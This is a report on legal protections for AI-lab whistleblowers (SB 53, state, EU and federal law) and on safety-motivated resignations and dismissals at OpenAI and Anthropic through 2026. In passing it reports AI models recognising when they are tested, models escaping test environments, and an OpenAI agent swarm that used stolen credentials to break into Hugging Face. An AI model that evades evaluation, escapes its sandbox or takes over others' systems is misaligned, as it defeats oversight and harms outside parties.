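SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin notes that the text doesn't specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list doesn't include journalists, outside safety evaluators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, even though the office collects reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public.

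Under SB 53, developers may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A non-disparagement agreement therefore could not bar a safety evaluator from writing to the Attorney General. SB 53 would not clearly block an agreement that took away equity for criticising the company in a newspaper, because it doesn't protect that criticism.

Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

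The monthly update is the part of SB 53 that most directly addresses the belief that reporting is futile. An employee who hears nothing for six months can't tell whether anyone read the report, and with monthly updates they should at least know that. The law doesn't require the company to agree or explain its reasoning, so executives can reject a concern and still comply.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will give the public an official count of one kind of AI whistleblowing, but it will not include concerns that stay inside the companies.

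### What happens if the company retaliates

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers rarely give it as the reason for a dismissal. SB 53 therefore divides the burden of proof. Suppose a lab fires an evaluator a month after she wrote to the Attorney General, and says her work was poor. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. If she does, the company must prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons.

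She can also ask the court for a temporary order against the company while the case continues. The court should grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from speaking. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

SB 53 does not spell out a right to back pay or damages, and Luskin expects litigation over what employees can recover. The law also lets companies require arbitration, which moves a dispute from open court to a private hearing. Employees can partly fill the gap in remedies by combining SB 53 with other California remedies, including a claim for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. But someone deciding whether to speak would have to ask a lawyer how these remedies work together, and lawyers might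 disagree.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited coverage to employees in safety roles. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would do.

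Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the bill's supporters took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, stressed that it protects reports about practices that break no law. The San Francisco Public Press found similar protections in aviation, motor vehicles and rail, though Wiener thought the bill was the first to offer them.

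Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is a good reason to limit who may receive a report, as SB 53 does, but a weaker reason to limit who may make one. A product engineer's letter to the Attorney General is no more likely to reach a competitor than an evaluator's, and the statute exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Limiting protection to covered employees also excludes outside contractors, who do some of the testing that labs rely on to find dangers.

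### New York, Illinois and Europe

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 inspired similar frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois. The two states' general whistleblower laws matter more for employee protection. New York lawmakers chose to rely on the existing section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects reports of what an employee reasonably believes is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. A person must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

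The Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered substantial and specific dangers since January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. The product engineer in the table probably had no protection in California but could have it in New York or Illinois. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the protections of the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with effect from 2 August 2026. The Directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may go straight to a public authority instead, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting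 tool in November 2025.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, and the AI Act makes that category fairly broad for frontier models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. The Directive also protects public disclosures, such as going to the press, if earlier reports to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. No Californian statute gives AI staff comparable protection.

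EU countries put the Directive into effect through their own national laws, which may do little for a researcher whose contract and office are in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, but British law has protected workers since 1998 when they disclose, in the public interest, a likely danger to anyone's health or safety.

### The federal bill

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. The bill would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national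 security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage for such a danger.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees in safety roles | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Danger | Catastrophic risk only | Any substantial and specific danger |
| Outside recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Attorney General, Congress |
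| Named remedies | Court orders, lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, lawyers' fees |
| Compulsory arbitration | Not prohibited | Prohibited |

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department had made no final decision within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights.

The bill does not protect disclosures to the press. Bullock and Arnold think it probably would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms either. AIWI wants Congress to protect public disclosure where other reports have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. It also wants courts to be able to intervene before a case is over, as they can under SB 53.

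The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed its prospects. They thought its best chance was an almost identical amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed the amendment in June. If neither passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the proposal will have to be reintroduced.

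The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is a rival proposal. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes it as turning leading state laws against retaliation into national standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also restricts state legislation for three years. Workers' protection would therefore depend heavily on which state's rules Congress copied, and California's narrow definition of an employee could become the national one.

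### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's staff gained more protections when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of securities rules. They can report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, and their employer can't force them into arbitration. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay with interest.

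The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay to employees who face retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that they must have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to claim it. The act also gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected if their tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million. By mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold.

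These laws concern what a company tells investors, so they would protect an employee who raises a safety concern only if it bears on those statements. Anthropic has already warned investors that its technology could be catastrophic, so an employee who repeated that warning would not be reporting fraud. But if the company told investors that a safeguard worked when its managers knew it had failed, an employee who reported this could have a strong claim. The employee would need to explain why the failure mattered to shareholders, which may feel odd when the concern is danger to the public.

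Some securities rules apply to private companies too. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's report of a possible violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, saying its agreements impeded such reports. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

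### Do protection and rewards bring people forward?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that companies did not disclose themselves, a larger share than either auditors or the SEC did. The employee share was 41% in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

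Dyck and colleagues attribute much of this difference to money. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. The government pays for a great deal of American healthcare, so these rewards are more often available there. Healthcare staff may also find fraud easier to see, which a comparison between industries can't rule out. Later research by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives under the same Act led to more lawsuits, with no evidence of more meritless ones.

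The evidence for job protection alone is weaker. Dyck and colleagues found no rise in the share of frauds exposed by employees after Sarbanes-Oxley introduced its protections, but they had only about two years of data from after the change.

For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 people who had claimed these rewards after helping to bring successful fraud cases against drug companies. All 26 said the reward had not motivated them. Of the 22 who worked for the companies, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. The median reward was about $3 million, but many thought their reward was small compared with the years of litigation and the damage to their careers. Half reported stress-related health problems.

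The interviews and the fraud statistics may both be right. Few people like to say they acted for money, but a reward can also matter without being the motive. It gives a lawyer a reason to take the case without charging in advance, and it helps support a whistleblower whose career is ruined. The interviews also leave out everyone whose case failed and everyone who considered the risks and kept quiet.

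Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers a reward. Adding one would be difficult because existing programmes pay a share of the money recovered after a violation. The most useful AI warning would come before any harm and might lead to no penalty. Even if there were a fine, SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, so a share would be small for a researcher with several million dollars in equity.

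### Is speaking from inside now safer?

The law gives current employees some advantages over former ones when they report confidentially. Under SB 53, an evaluator at a Californian lab can report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, and the company may not lawfully fire her for it or enforce a contract to stop her. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees, so her position would be less certain if she resigned first. New York, the EU and the federal bill, however, all cover people who have left.

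She also has more to lose while she is employed. If the company fires her illegally, she may spend years in court trying to recover her salary and unvested equity, and no court can make colleagues include her in discussions again. More than half of the well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study suffered retaliation, many in industries that already had laws against it. Someone who has resigned has already given up their salary and unvested equity, so an employer has fewer ways to punish them.

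Criticizing an AI lab publicly is riskier while still employed there. California's whistleblower statutes don't protect an employee who takes a safety concern to a newspaper, so the company can usually fire them for it and may also sue if they revealed confidential information. After resigning, they risk only the lawsuit, and they can reduce that risk by sticking to public facts. In the worked example, employees took the greatest personal risk by speaking publicly while employed and the least by raising a concern internally. SB 53 makes raising a concern internally safer for some employees but doesn't change the risk of speaking publicly while employed.

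## What do the departures from AI labs show?

Few of the people who said they left AI labs over safety accused their employer of breaking the law. Most had lost confidence in where the company or the whole industry was heading. Several had first argued about this at work, sometimes with leaders who shared much of their worry. Leaving gave them a public audience, which was enormous by 2026, but companies have changed little in response.

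The table compares ten people who left between 2023 and 2026. Eight chose to explain their worries publicly. Tom Cunningham put his in a message to colleagues that reached the press, and Ilya Sutskever gave no reason when he left.

| Who left | Main concern | Raised inside | What prompted leaving | How they spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Dangers of AI in general | Little public detail | Wish to speak freely; age | Newspaper interview at once |
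| William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | OpenAI's direction and security | Little public detail | Lost faith in its decisions | Interviews and Senate testimony months later |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety losing out to products | To company leaders | Long disagreement with them | Posts on X within days |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, May 2024 | Sam Altman's honesty | To independent directors | No reason given | Friendly farewell post |
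| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Labs and the world unready for advanced AI | To colleagues, by his account | Wish for independence | Essay the same day |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | Race between labs | Little public detail | Break-up of Brundage's team | Posts on X ten weeks later |
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI, September 2025 | Research turning into advocacy | To colleagues, on leaving | The same concern | WIRED reported his message |
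| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | To colleagues, on leaving | Wish for different work | Published his letter at once |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Adverts in ChatGPT | Little public detail | Start of the adverts | Newspaper essay within days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Race to superintelligence | Little public detail | Competition; models harder to monitor | Posts on X the same day |

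An investigator could have checked only a few of these concerns. Leike's came closest to an accusation that the company had broken a commitment. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI more capable than people. Leike and Sutskever led the team responsible, Superalignment. Leike wrote when he left that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. But because the promise covered four years, an employee who complained in the first year would have had trouble proving a breach.

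Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that, for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. A security team can test a claim like that and fix the weaknesses. Most of the other departures were over how a company weighed safety or honesty against growth, and an audit would not have settled those disagreements.

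### Leaving to speak freely

Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google after ten years so he could talk freely about the risks, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). He had no complaint about Google. On the day his interview appeared in The New York Times, he wrote on Twitter that the company had acted very responsibly.

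In a 2025 podcast interview, Hinton said Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety. But he felt it would be wrong to say things that damaged the company while it employed him, even if he could get away with it. His reason resembles the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson studied, rather than fear or futility. No internal channel would have helped, because he wanted to warn the public. He was also 75 and famous, so he gave up less by leaving than a young researcher would.

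Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence and left after six years. In his essay he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted to publish with fewer restrictions and to judge the industry without working for one of its companies. He also thought he had finished much of what he had joined to do. Colleagues had told him they valued his willingness to raise concerns, so he had also spoken up while working there. OpenAI disbanded his team and said it supported his decision.

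Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, left a few weeks later. In later interviews, he linked his decision to the break-up of Brundage's team, which made him unsure whether he could still work on the questions he cared about. He said nothing publicly until late January 2025, when he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab knew how to align such systems. Anyone counting resignations in December would have recorded him as leaving without public criticism. His criticism later became more specific. In October 2025, he wrote in The New York Times about OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content and asked the company to prove it had dealt with the risks to users' mental health.

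An employee can have more than one motive for leaving. Kokotajlo told senators that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence in it and partly "so I could speak more freely" (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

### Losing the argument inside

Leike could take his case directly to OpenAI's leaders, and he still lost the argument. He wrote that they had disagreed until they "finally reached a breaking point". Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue the same kind of research, so resigning did not end his career.

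Cunningham, an economist, studied how AI affects work and the economy. WIRED reported in December 2025 that his parting message described a tension between rigorous analysis and serving as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company putting AI into the world had to take responsibility for the results as well as study them. Cunningham had kept his criticism inside the company, and it became public only because someone passed the message on.

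Hitzig resigned as OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT. In her New York Times essay, she argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. OpenAI had promised that adverts would not influence the chatbot's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. Hitzig expected the first adverts to keep to those promises, but she feared the company would later break them because it would come to depend on the money. Since she was worried about future breaches, a compliance officer would have had nothing to investigate yet.

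Sharma's complaint is harder to assess. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as writing that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But he named no decision in the letter that Anthropic had got wrong, and he warned of several interconnected crises besides AI. He had also tried to improve matters from inside, and wrote that he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency, which was meant to help the company live up to its values. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

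### People who left and said little

In his farewell post in May 2024, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. The post gave no sign that he had ever objected to anything. But in October 2025, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he described a 52-page memo he had written before the board removed Altman in 2023 and had sent to the independent directors at their request. In it, he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

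Few employees have raised a concern inside an AI lab with greater effect, since the directors removed the chief executive, if only for a few days. The memo was mainly about Altman's conduct, not the safety of a particular model. In March 2024, OpenAI said that an outside law firm had reviewed the episode and found that there had been a breakdown in trust and that the board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. Lichtenberg nevertheless lists Sutskever among those who left amid disputes over safety. Both descriptions could be partly right, because a director who doubts the chief executive's honesty has less reason to believe what he says about safety.

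A departure can also look like a protest even when the person leaving says it isn't. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment research. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had supported this research and that he was not leaving for lack of support. His statement may have been sincere or merely polite.

Most people who leave quietly are much less prominent. Kokotajlo told Fortune that same month that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16 during the year, and he described people "individually giving up". His figures were a critic's estimate, and some of those people may have left for ordinary reasons. But only a handful ever explained themselves publicly, so the departures that outsiders know about are probably a minority of those in which safety played some part.

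### The "right to warn" letter

Saunders and Kokotajlo were among the 13 current and former employees, some of them anonymous, who signed the June 2024 letter, and Hinton endorsed it. The letter was less about the dangers of any model than about what employees could do when they saw one. Its signatories asked companies to:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk
- give staff an anonymous route to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
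- let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protected trade secrets
- promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff. The reply did not settle the central complaint that the companies themselves controlled the channels for raising concerns.

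OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to drop their non-disparagement agreements before the signatories' letter appeared on 4 June, so the letter did not start the change.

SB 53 partly met the signatories' request for an anonymous way to report concerns, although it covers only some employees and created no independent body to receive their reports. The letter probably helped bring the subject to legislators' attention, but the bill had other supporters and passed more than a year later, so nobody can say how much the signatories contributed. Their request to protect people who go public has largely failed in the United States.

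### Jacob Coxon

Coxon worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not understand what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did, but that they were locked in a race because they trusted nobody else to win it responsibly.

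It is unclear what concerns Coxon had raised internally. Neither Axios' *Scoop*, based on an interview with him the next day, nor the Associated Press account in Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) mentions him talking to a manager or using a reporting channel. He had certainly heard the dangers of AI discussed, because he wrote that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press would "express fear privately", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him. Marks, replying to him while still at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Telling them that AI was dangerous would have given them no new information. Coxon could have asked them to slow down, but it is unclear whether he did.

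Coxon also had no incident to report. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left because of that pressure and because models were becoming harder to monitor. The models now routinely recognised when researchers were testing them, he said, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead.

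No single company could have carried out the remedy Coxon had in mind. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the episode, reports that Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary. He also wrote that the final stage of AI development should not begin "from a private company's Slack". Anthropic's leaders could have stopped their own work, but they could not have imposed a ban on OpenAI. If Coxon wanted governments to act, speaking to the public made more sense than filing an internal report.

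Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff had to stay six before any equity vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation, which counters the suspicion that people warn of extinction to advertise powerful products. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Nobody has published the value of what he gave up at Anthropic.

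Coxon's short time at Anthropic also drew criticism. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could be so certain "after six weeks on the job". paddo cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would also mean he stayed less than four months. A newcomer's account of how Anthropic makes decisions deserves caution. But Coxon had worked in the industry for three years, and three current Anthropic researchers publicly supported his description of what people in the labs believe.

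Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is sincere but much weaker evidence that it is justified, because people who work together can share a mistake. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim that extinction was near "absolutely preposterous" and thought that insiders had absorbed it from those around them. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had frightened the public without explaining what people should do. Coxon's proposed ban was at least a partial answer, though it was directed at governments.

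Anthropic did not immediately comment, but paddo reports that it later gave CBS a statement about the strength of its safeguards. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). According to paddo, he told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training. He and Coxon largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether a company that recognised it should carry on.

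### Why so many people saw the posts

Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's, according to Lichtenberg. X can count the same reader more than once, but that can't explain such a large difference. Leike was also far more senior than Coxon and had made a similar argument two years earlier.

paddo attributes the reach to the replies, in which Anthropic employees confirmed what Coxon had written. Lichtenberg emphasises the timing. By September 2026 many Americans had turned against AI for unrelated reasons. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey 64% said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. A public that already distrusted the industry was more likely to pass on a warning from inside it.

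Lichtenberg also describes an *availability cascade*, a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. This can happen with a true claim as easily as with a false one. Coxon's huge audience therefore doesn't make his warning any more credible than Hinton's or Leike's.

Coxon also wanted a large audience. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently spoken to the paper beforehand, as people with an announcement to make ordinarily do.

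### Which explanations fit

Fear of punishment explains the anonymous signatures on the 2024 letter better than the named resignations. None of the ten people in the table is known to have left because they feared dismissal, and Leike, Brundage and Sutskever had all spoken up at work. But people who were too afraid to object at work may also have been too afraid to say publicly why they left, in which case they would not appear in the table.

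The futility explanation fits Leike and the colleagues whom Kokotajlo described as giving up. Adler and Coxon's sense of futility differed from the kind found in studies of ordinary workplaces. Detert and Treviño's interviewees thought their immediate boss lacked the power to solve a problem. In a race between labs, even a chief executive who agrees with an employee may feel unable to slow down while competitors carry on, so going over the boss's head may not help.

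Exit contracts penalized people for speaking out after they left, so they can't explain why people wait until then to speak. They may explain why some former employees waited longer or said less. Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and gave most of his interviews after the company had backed down over the contracts. But Leike published his criticism on 17 May, the day Vox revealed the contracts and six days before OpenAI released anyone from them. Several former OpenAI employees have spoken openly since then, which would fit with the contracts having held people back. However, journalists were also paying far more attention to AI by that time, so the change in the contracts may not be the reason.

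Hinton said he left mainly to reach a public audience, which was also an important reason for Brundage and Kokotajlo. Resigning itself helps a person get that audience, because it gives reporters an event to write about and because giving up a well-paid job suggests that the person is sincere.

Loss of confidence in the company's direction is the most common reason in the table, but it explains why people leave better than why they speak. Many of the OpenAI safety staff who left in 2024 may have lost confidence too, and most said little. Those who did speak often had a secure position to go to. Leike went to Anthropic, Cunningham went to METR, Hitzig had a fellowship at Harvard, and Brundage and Kokotajlo went on to run nonprofits. Their situation resembled that of British ministers who resign in protest but keep their seats in Parliament. Coxon is a partial exception, since he announced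 his departure without a new employer to vouch for him.

### What the departures changed

The clearest change in a company's conduct came when OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements after Kokotajlo refused to sign one. The demand was specific and easy to meet, a journalist had the documents, and OpenAI had no good public defence. None of this was true of Leike's complaint that safety came second to products.

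Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests that the resignations and the criticism around them had some influence, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and might have set up a committee anyway. Altman was one of the first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions until he left the committee that September. OpenAI did not rebuild the team that Leike had led.

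The departures may have left OpenAI with less internal criticism. The company broke up Leike's and Brundage's teams when they left, and Adler left afterwards. Hirschman described something similar in schools that lose their most demanding parents. The loss to safety research as a whole was smaller, because Leike continued his work at a competitor and Brundage began promoting independent audits of AI companies.

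The public criticism in Cunningham's message and Hitzig's essay had no visible effect on OpenAI's policy. Kwon defended the company's approach to research, and it continued with its adverts. Sharma had not asked Anthropic for anything it could grant or refuse. Hinton had made no demands of Google either, but he influenced public debate. His warning, coming from a Nobel laureate, made it easier for others to discuss extinction without seeming eccentric, although Lichtenberg found that politicians responded much less to Hinton than they later did to Coxon.

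Coxon's resignation probably made executives state their views sooner and more plainly, but there is little sign that it changed what they were doing. Amodei's essay came four days after the resignation, but he had already signed the July statement asking for tools to slow AI development. Shortly before Coxon posted, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for caution and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*. Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused some testing over the summer, after their models broke out of test environments.

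paddo concluded on 13 September that Amodei's agreement had "changed nothing". That was the day Amodei spoke to CNN, too early for anyone to know.

Politicians reacted quickly. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill, though passing a bill is much harder than supporting one. Senator Bernie Sanders used the posts to promote legislation to pause AI development, but he had already been working on it.

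Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, invited Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, and he confirmed that he would, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, were also expected to testify. One of Menin's proposals would give whistleblowers who report a violation by an AI company part of any fine the city recovers. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers such a reward. Menin's proposal would do little for someone with Coxon's concern, because he had not reported a violation.

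At the hearing, the companies had to answer in the same room as their critics. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them.

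## What happens to staff who speak up while still employed?

Of the people who have criticised an AI lab while working there, some lost their jobs, several suffered no known penalty, and one received a new title. When a company dismissed a critic, it gave a reason other than the criticism, and outsiders could seldom check it. The critic's colleagues often couldn't check it either, so they may have learned to keep quiet even from a dismissal that had nothing to do with safety.

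### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

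Both men also studied whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of a dangerous plan. Korbak had looked into why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible and open to outside scrutiny.

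On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra's design, which reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month its security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected the three of giving Greenblatt details of its model designs. They say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and deny being The Information's source.

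Each of the three describes a different explanation from OpenAI. The table draws on their public posts, their joint letter and two accounts in Fortune, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
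| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access left over from recruiting work, had asked the IT staff to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | His work involved other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak said he was given a reason only verbally, in a meeting with the head of safety, before a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

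OpenAI has described the misconduct only in general terms. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. After the researchers went public, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

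Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak's job may have required him to talk to METR, and he may still have sent METR something that the rules forbade. The disappearing messages don't show which account is right, because they would have erased any evidence of a leak or any evidence that could clear the researchers, and many people who work on security use them routinely. Wang agrees that she opened the email, so the dispute in her case is over whether a mistake she says she reported at once deserved dismissal.

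On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they had before. If people could suddenly lose their jobs for normal conduct, they argued, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access.

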